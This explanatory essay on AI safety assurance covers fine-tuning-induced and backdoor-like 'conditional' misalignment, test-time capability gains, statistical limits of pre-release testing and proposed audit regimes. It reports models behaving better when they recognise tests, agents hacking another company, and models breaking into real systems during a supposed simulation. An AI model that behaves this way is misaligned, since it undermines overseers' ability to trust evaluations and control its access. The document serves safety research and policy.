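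The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues used many kinds of data besides insecure code, and they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, so they did not cover the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent cases. Ministral-3-14B lost some general ability during the training, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence, but the result is still a reason not to assume that small models are safe to fine-tune.

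An assessor may eventually be able to estimate how susceptible a model is to emergent misalignment before customers fine-tune it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that signals inside a model before fine-tuning could help predict its behavior on particular questions afterward. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern already present before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. An assessor can also fine-tune trial copies on bad data, as Domingues and colleagues did. Even with all these methods, an assessor would not know what data customers will use.

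The developer's control over further training depends on how customers get the model. If they fine-tune it through the developer's service, the developer can inspect the data and refuse some of it, but may miss harmful examples. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. If customers can download the model, the developer has no control over further training and may never learn of it.

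The damage can also be hard to detect afterward. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, yet their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of computer code.

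In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who had not seen the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

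### Better tools and more attempts

People can make a model more capable without training it at all. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed early techniques of this kind, along with some that needed a little fine-tuning. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = computing power needed to train an equally good model without the technique ÷ computing power used to train the original model

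Researchers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the tools improved the smaller model's results on these tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The individual figures are rough because they are based on other people's published results.

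Later measurements show that the gains depend heavily on the task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the best models in basic software with the best systems that outside programmers had built around models. In late 2024 the outside systems had an almost 40% higher success rate on software engineering tasks, but the gap later narrowed. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models larger token budgets and let them submit repeated answers:

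| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

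The small gains on the two software tests are unsurprising because their budgets less than doubled. On HealthBench, increasing the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems.

Extra attempts help most when a model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when testers provided feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they did not. Hacking provides this feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails. In AISI's hacking tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold for dangerous ability.

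New models can also make old ones more capable. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes strong models building software that helps weaker models solve problems, without changing the weaker models' parameters. A system that passed an assessment last year could therefore become more dangerous because another developer released a better model this year.

An assessor can expect improvements of this kind but can't predict how large they will be. Past gains are an unreliable guide, since AISI found that newer models benefit more from large budgets. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, taking precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If a 30% success rate would be dangerous and later tools might add 25 points, the developer should act at 5%. A buffer that wide would produce many false alarms, and the right width probably differs between hacking and medical advice.

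Developers can limit the tokens and tools available to models that run on their own computers, but not to models that people have downloaded. Assessors can detect gains from new tools by repeating earlier tests with them, as long as they still have access to the old model. METR made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

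### More use, more autonomy and more access

A system can also become riskier because people rely on it for more important things. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone writing a cover letter. AISI found that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

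AISI also found that people increasingly entrust AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, with high-stakes work such as transferring assets. If an agent drafts a payment to the wrong account, an employee who checks the draft can fix the mistake in a minute, but if the agent can send the money itself, the same mistake can cost the whole payment. As in the earlier prescription example, the harm grows while the error rate stays the same. Misconduct by agents is also a documented problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face.

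The general trend toward autonomy was foreseeable. In AISI's tests, the best models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025, and people delegate more to a system that succeeds more often. Predicting which accounts a particular customer will connect is much harder. Customers choose among the connections the developer offers and decide how closely to supervise the agent. A developer that runs the system can see much of this in its own records, but an assessor can see it only if the developer or the customers share it.

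### Changes outside the system

Some changes in risk come from outside the system and its customers. When tokens get cheaper, more people can afford long hacking attempts. New safeguards elsewhere can reduce the risk, for example when software companies fix the weaknesses that a model is good at finding.

An AI system's risk can also change as similar systems spread. AISI's trends report put openly available models between four and eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If a closed model can help with an attack and an open model can do the same six months later, the total danger has probably grown, but the closed model's contribution to it has shrunk. A certificate that does not specify whether it measures the total danger or the model's contribution could be right about one and wrong about the other.

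Hostile users can change their behavior even faster. When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016, Twitter users baited it into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours, according to Michigan Public. An assessor could reasonably have expected people to try this, but not to succeed so quickly.

Developers have almost no control over these changes, although they can respond by tightening safeguards or withdrawing a system. Prices and new models are easy to track because companies announce them. Attackers' plans usually become visible only after an attack, and even then it may be unclear which AI system the attackers used.

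### How a company differs

Company accounts also become outdated, sometimes within weeks, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. But a company remains a single organization whose managers approve its major loans and record what it buys and sells, so an auditor who returns the next year can find most of the changes in those records. A company's customers also can't each copy the company, change how their copy works, and keep trading under the auditor's old report.

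Customers can change an AI model through further training after it has been assessed. Domingues and colleagues turned eight models into 104 versions, and versions of the same model behaved differently depending on the training data. An assessor who had examined only the original eight would not have known how safe each of the 104 was. Mistakes also spread when a model is copied. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users within two days, whereas a bad loan at one bank does not automatically appear in other banks' accounts.

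AI systems are in one respect easier to deal with than banks, which cannot undo a run on their deposits. A developer that keeps an old version of its system can restore it, as OpenAI did in about a day. An assessor can also use the old version to find out why a certificate failed. If a system certified in January behaves dangerously in June, the assessor can repeat the June test on the January version, using only the tools and budget available in January. If the old version also behaves dangerously, the January assessment missed an existing risk, but if it doesn't, a later change is the likelier explanation.

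## What testing before release can and cannot support

Even if an AI system never changed after its assessment, the assessor would still have to judge millions of future uses from a much smaller number of tests before release. If the system passed every test, it could still have failures too rare to appear in testing, and a popular system is used often enough that those failures could still occur.

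### The rule of three

Suppose a medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of the questions it receives. If the test questions are independent, the chance that it answers all n of them safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the assessor can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is the one for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

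Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a chatbot answers 30,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000 questions. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If people ask the chatbot 10 million questions a day, that failure rate would still allow 1,000 dangerous answers a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the assessor would need 30 million test answers without a dangerous mistake, which is as many questions as the public asks in three days.

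The true failure rate may be far below the limit, which is not an estimate of that rate. The tests can't distinguish a chatbot that never fails from one that fails on average once in 10,000 questions, because about one in 20 chatbots that fail that often would also pass all 30,000 tests.

Testing works well for common failures. Running 3,000 tests without a failure is enough to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, which may be all a company wants to know about software that drafts its advertisements.

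### Tests that resemble use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are like a random sample of real use. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's questions are in a language the testers never tried. The tests then provide no direct evidence about 100,000 questions a day. If the chatbot fails on one in 100 of them, it gives another 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and no number of further tests in English would reveal the problem.

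The tests also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 300 questions and reworded each one 100 times, they have 30,000 tests. But if the chatbot handles all versions of a question equally well or badly, those tests provide only as much information as 300 would, and the limit is one failure in 100.

Attackers break the assumption completely, because they look for the inputs that cause failures. Suppose an odd phrase makes the chatbot explain how to poison someone, and the phrase turns up once in 10 billion ordinary questions. Ordinary users would trigger the failure about once every three years. An attacker who finds the phrase can trigger the failure every time and post the phrase online for others to use. For this kind of failure, the assessor needs to know how much skill and time it takes to find the phrase, which a random sample of ordinary questions can't show.

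New uses cause a similar problem without any ill will. People invent them after release, so no sample drawn beforehand can include them.

### Reliability that only long use can show

Engineers ran into these limits when they began to put software in control of aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far anyone could trust a program that had run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that the program will run for a further time t without failing is:

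t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The same formula works for uses instead of hours. A chatbot that has passed 30,000 tests has a 50% chance of answering its next 30,000 questions without a failure. At 10 million questions a day, that would take about four minutes.

Civil airliners had a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The target is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But an observer with no other evidence would need to see a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a catastrophic failure to conclude that there was a 50% chance of another billion without one.

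Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it helps less than engineers hope. Suppose a company has used the same methods to build ten programs, all of which met the target. If we know nothing else about the methods, the chance that the eleventh will also meet it is 11 in 12. A 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is large for a system that is supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and the calculation assumes that the new program resembles the old ones. AI developers have few earlier systems to point to, and they design each new one to do things the earlier ones could not.

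Software is also harder to test than a bridge because a program that handles a hard input may still fail on an easy one. A bridge that holds 60 tons will hold 40, so engineers can overload it once and learn that it will carry any lighter load.

Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. After 40 failures in one military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the assessor needs another long failure-free run after each repair.

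Some complex systems become extremely reliable. The Bell telephone company's switches were reportedly out of service for no more than three minutes a year, but engineers knew this only because many copies had been in use. If a developer built an AI system that safe, nobody could confirm it on the day of release.

The civil aviation guidelines of the time prescribed good practice and documentation instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because no method could estimate those errors with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate protection. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later international standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that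 very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The nuclear rule suits AI better than the aviation one. An assessor can check that a developer followed good practice, but good practice has no known connection to a failure rate. A separate safeguard, such as a pharmacist who checks every prescription an AI system drafts, means that assessors have less to prove through testing.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

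The rule of three uses only whether the system failed each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more by measuring how close the system came to failing. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so it may refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. The paper calls the chance of a bad answer to a particular request its elicitation probability.

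Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests most likely to elicit a harmful response. As people send more requests, the chance that one of them will be unusually effective grows. Jones and colleagues forecast this growth with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They plot these against the logarithm of how rare such a score is, fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of requests. The line implies that each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same proportion. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts:

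| Number of different requests | Chance that the worst one gets a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Between the first two rows, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third again at every step. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no bad answers, yet could forecast that a million requests would include one that gets a bad answer about once in 15 attempts.

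Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, including test sets as small as 100, 72% were. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been very far off. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points in absolute terms.

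An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it makes a developer feel safe. The method underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest. The first method also forecast fairly well how models would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model might not choose the same actions in real work.

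Most of the experiments on dangerous substances measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than sampling whole answers and judging them. In a smaller, more realistic experiment with whole answers, the researchers correctly predicted three times out of four that at least one request would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts depend heavily on which requests happen to be in the test set, because only ten of them determine the line. If none of the test requests resembles the most dangerous kind, the line won't reflect that danger. The largest forecasts predicted the worst request among 90,000, which a system with 10 million uses a day would receive in about 13 minutes. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for much larger numbers of requests, but checking this would have been too expensive.

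More seriously, the method assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. In the experiments, another model wrote all the requests from one set of instructions and did not learn from its failures. A human attacker reads each refusal and tries something different. Jones and colleagues say they did not study such attackers or people who find new uses for a model. They suggest building test sets from past conversations, which should make forecasts of ordinary misuse more reliable. They also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment as new requests arrive.

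This method is still a considerable improvement on counting clean tests. After 900 clean tests, the rule of three can't exclude a failure rate of one in 300 or show whether the system is close to failing. The method gives some indication of how close it is, but only by assuming a shape for the part of the curve that nobody has observed.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are about the easiest case for judging an AI system by its record. Nearly everyone agrees on what a crash is, companies have to report crashes to the US government, and human drivers provide a base rate. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would need to drive to show that they were no deadlier than people. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives:

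3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and would have to drive farther if there were a single death. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would require about 96 deaths.

By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the first of these distances. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, about 180 instead of more than 1,000. That difference is much too large to be due to chance. The analysis also found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about three instead of 58.

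Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a perfect record would only just rule out a human-level death rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same mileage is enough to compare injury rates but not death rates.

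An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the institute's results and Waymo's differ on where the reduction is largest. The institute found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's figures for injury crashes, San Francisco had the largest reduction of the three, at 90%. The studies covered different distances and used different human benchmarks, so both could be right, but anyone setting an insurance premium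 in San Francisco would have to choose between them.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Strigini pointed out, in a message quoted in Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, but Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. Waymo replies, correctly, that researchers often group different versions of a safety technology together, and that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. If the latest version had driven 20 million miles without a death, for example, the rule of three would still allow a death rate 14 times the human one. An assessor who wants a tighter limit has to assume that the older versions are a good guide to the new one.

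The record also doesn't cover some roads. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

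The suspension is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo had driven too little on freeways to include them. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that the cars travel only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The results also do not show how the cars would handle snow, since the cities in the data get hardly any. A certificate based on this record would have been right about city streets, but a passenger could not have assumed that it covered the whole journey.

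The freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in the injury statistics. Regulators acted on what might have happened. They had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May. Waymo had made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the cars continued to enter construction zones. This illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a repair needs its own period of successful use before anyone can rely on it.

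### Catastrophes without a base rate

The worst things an AI system might do, such as helping a group release an engineered virus, haven't happened often enough to have a known frequency. Without that base rate, a reader can't turn a test result into a probability the way a lender can with a going-concern opinion.

Waiting for a safety record to accumulate would take too long, and the first failure would provide very useful data only after it had harmed people. Suppose a regulator would accept a one in 1,000 chance per year that a given system causes a catastrophe. By the rule of three, supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe. With 100 similar systems in use, this would take 30 years, and developers would have replaced all of them many times by then.

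Car safety researchers can use injuries to estimate the risk of death before there are enough deaths to measure it directly, because the ratio of injuries to deaths is roughly known. No one knows how many minor AI incidents occur for each catastrophe, or whether they have the same causes, so a chatbot may give fewer rude answers this year without becoming any less useful to a terrorist.

Assessors therefore test whether a model has the abilities that a catastrophe would require, as in Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2. This is sensible because a model that can't help design a novel weapon won't do so however many people ask, and the assessor can conclude this without a base rate. If the model completes a dangerous task even once, the assessor knows it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have the ability even though the assessor did not find the right way to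 draw it out.

Correctly finding that a model has a dangerous ability doesn't establish its risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get past its safeguards, and what else they would need to cause harm. Car crash counts already reflect all the relevant factors, but an AI assessor has to estimate each factor separately and multiply the estimates, often with no data for some of them.

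### Models that recognize tests

Researchers have found that advanced AI models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some behave better during tests they recognize. If a model does this, its test results don't reliably show how it normally behaves, even if the test questions are identical to ones users ask.

Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognizes, and the assessor runs 30,000 clean tests. Only the unrecognized ones are evidence about ordinary use:

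| Share of tests the model recognizes | Useful tests | Failure rate the tests still allow | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |

If the model recognizes every test, the results are no evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. The assessor usually doesn't know whether the model recognizes the tests. Its reasoning traces sometimes mention that it suspects a test, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one.

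A model that recognizes a test may still give the same results. On a mathematics exam, for example, it will probably give the same answers as it would to a student. Recognition matters most in tests of conduct, such as whether a model will deceive its user, and in tests of dangerous abilities that a model might have a reason to hide. Replaying real conversations should make tests harder to recognize and closer to ordinary use.

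Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, as Anthropic's did when they broke into real systems during what they had been told was a simulation.

### Sudden jumps

Extrapolating from test results also assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. Mowshowitz doubted in November 2026 that threshold tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in advance. If successive models score 1, 2 and 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of their scientific plans, a developer may expect the next to score 4, but those results don't rule out an 8.

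Developers who test every new model before release do not need to foresee a jump in capability if it comes from training and their tests are sensitive enough to detect it. They would still need to foresee a jump that comes after release, when someone finds a much better way to use a model that has already passed.

Detecting a jump just before release also leaves little time to respond. Staff may already have been using the model for weeks, and safeguards designed for a score of 4 may be inadequate for an 8. The developer would then have to delay the release to build better safeguards, just when the new model's abilities made it most valuable to sell.

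## What a credible AI safety certificate would have to say

The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York require developers to describe their tests and safeguards, but none requires an outside assessor to state how likely a system is to cause a disaster next year. Several proposals would add outside scrutiny, but they don't specify what an assessor should promise or for how long.

### What the law requires

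Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the developer does the check itself and signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside organizations called notified bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Their certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the developer does not fix it, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate.

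The developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. The developer must also collect data on the system's performance for as long as people use it, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI inside products. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The legislators cited delays in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment and in preparing technical standards, which were unfinished when they set the original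 dates.

Separate EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published the month before. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It must update the report if, for example, the model gains new tools or a serious incident casts doubt on the reasoning. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. This report is closer to an AI safety certificate than anything else in current law, but the developer writes it and the public may see only a summary.

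California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of how much outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about this risk, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, including forecasts that turn out wrong.

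New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March aligned the act with California's law and let the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires developers to hire an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring this, along with regular reports on a developer's overall level of risk.

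### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and an auditor at a higher level takes less on trust:

| Level | Length of the work | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need expert prompting, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
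| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

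At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests the system from outside and relies on the company's word for the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and interviews staff about how they actually make decisions. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision and follows major training runs as they happen. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and hardware checks, because it is meant to satisfy readers who assume the company will cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

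In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable and that AAL-2 would probably follow by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

A higher level means that the auditor is more certain of a conclusion, not that the conclusion covers more of the future. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same negative form for limited assurance. In the AAL-2 sample, the auditor confirms that the company followed its release procedure. Even at AAL-4, the auditor confirms only that the company is complying with agreed restrictions now. The higher levels still help with future risk, because an auditor who is always present can quickly correct an outdated conclusion.

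### Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test it for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The fourth principle would limit how fast AI can improve itself without human involvement, and the fifth would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

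The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This divides the work sensibly, since the assessor would estimate the risk and an accountable official would decide whether to accept it. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But he runs Anthropic, which would be subject to these rules and already follows some of them, so they might burden it less than its competitors.

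One way to enforce the speed limit would be to make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Such a wait could give assessors time to finish before a model's influence spreads. Fourteen days is too short even for most AAL-1 audits, but six weeks would be enough for many.

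A law of this kind would still need details that nobody has supplied about the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessor institutions on which a certificate depends. In a critique of a rival framework from OpenAI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified these much less fully than its limits on state laws.

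### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards recognized by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. The paragraph on developers is much weaker. They agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so they could largely continue as before.

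*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. The criticism is fair, because the signatories did not agree on a shared limit for risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In September, by contrast, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

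The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would help people judge assessors. At present, anyone comparing two assessors has to work from reports on different systems, written in different ways.

### A sample certificate

None of these laws or proposals contains the wording of a certificate about future risk. A useful one might look like this invented example:

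| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | Model K, version 4.1, with the instructions and safeguards in place on March 1 |
| Uses | Ordinary and foreseeable use through the developer's own service |
| Conditions | No further training by customers, and no more than 10 million tokens per task |
| Harm | A cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage and that would not have succeeded without the model |
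| Probability | Between 0.2% and 1% before the certificate expires |
| Expiry | June 30 |
| Events that void it | A change outside the approved plan, or a published method that defeats the safeguards |
| Monitoring | The developer sends the assessor weekly figures on attempted and successful misuse |
| Withdrawal | The assessor announces any withdrawal within 48 hours |
| Liability | The assessor pays up to $20 million for harm caused by careless work |

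This is a conditional prediction with a probability attached, and each element is open to an objection.

### The version and its uses

Naming a version is little help if the developer then runs a different one. AAL-2 auditors would check for this by recording a model's statistical signature, a pattern in its outputs that they can later compare with the outputs of the model the public is using. But a signature might not reveal a change in the surrounding software, like the one xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. The certificate therefore has to cover the model's instructions and safeguards too, and the assessor needs a way to check them.

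A developer could also define the approved uses so narrowly that every accident fell outside them. If the certificate covered only "lawful business use", it would exclude all cyberattacks. The European Parliament and Council faced a similar problem in July 2026 when they banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. They applied the ban to systems intended for this purpose, and also to systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Their test for adequate safeguards includes foreseeable ways of getting around them without significant technical modification. An AI safety certificate could likewise cover a user who tricks the model with clever wording, but not one who downloads a model and retrains it.

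### The conditions

Conditions can also make a certificate meaningless, because each one excludes more accidents from the assessor's responsibility. The PCAOB bans conditional wording in going-concern opinions, but an AI assessor needs some conditions, since nobody can vouch for what a customer might later do to a model.

The assessor could instead publish the share of use that meets the certificate's conditions. If customers send Model K 10 million requests a day and 4 million go to versions that they have trained further, the certificate covers 60% of use. A hospital could ask its supplier whether the certificate covers the version it uses. The developer can calculate this share from its records for models on its own computers, but nobody could calculate it for a model that people download.

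### The expiry date

An expiry date forces somebody to look for changes that may otherwise go unnoticed, such as customers gradually giving the model more authority. The developer will notice its own updates, and the public may notice a new attack, but these other changes are easier to miss. Any expiry date is somewhat arbitrary, since Model K could become dangerous in April and will not suddenly become dangerous when its certificate expires on June 30.

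In the EU, a notified body's certificate can last four years or more, while under the code of practice, developers should update their reports on the most capable models every six months. A six-month limit is more realistic for a general-purpose model, given that OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

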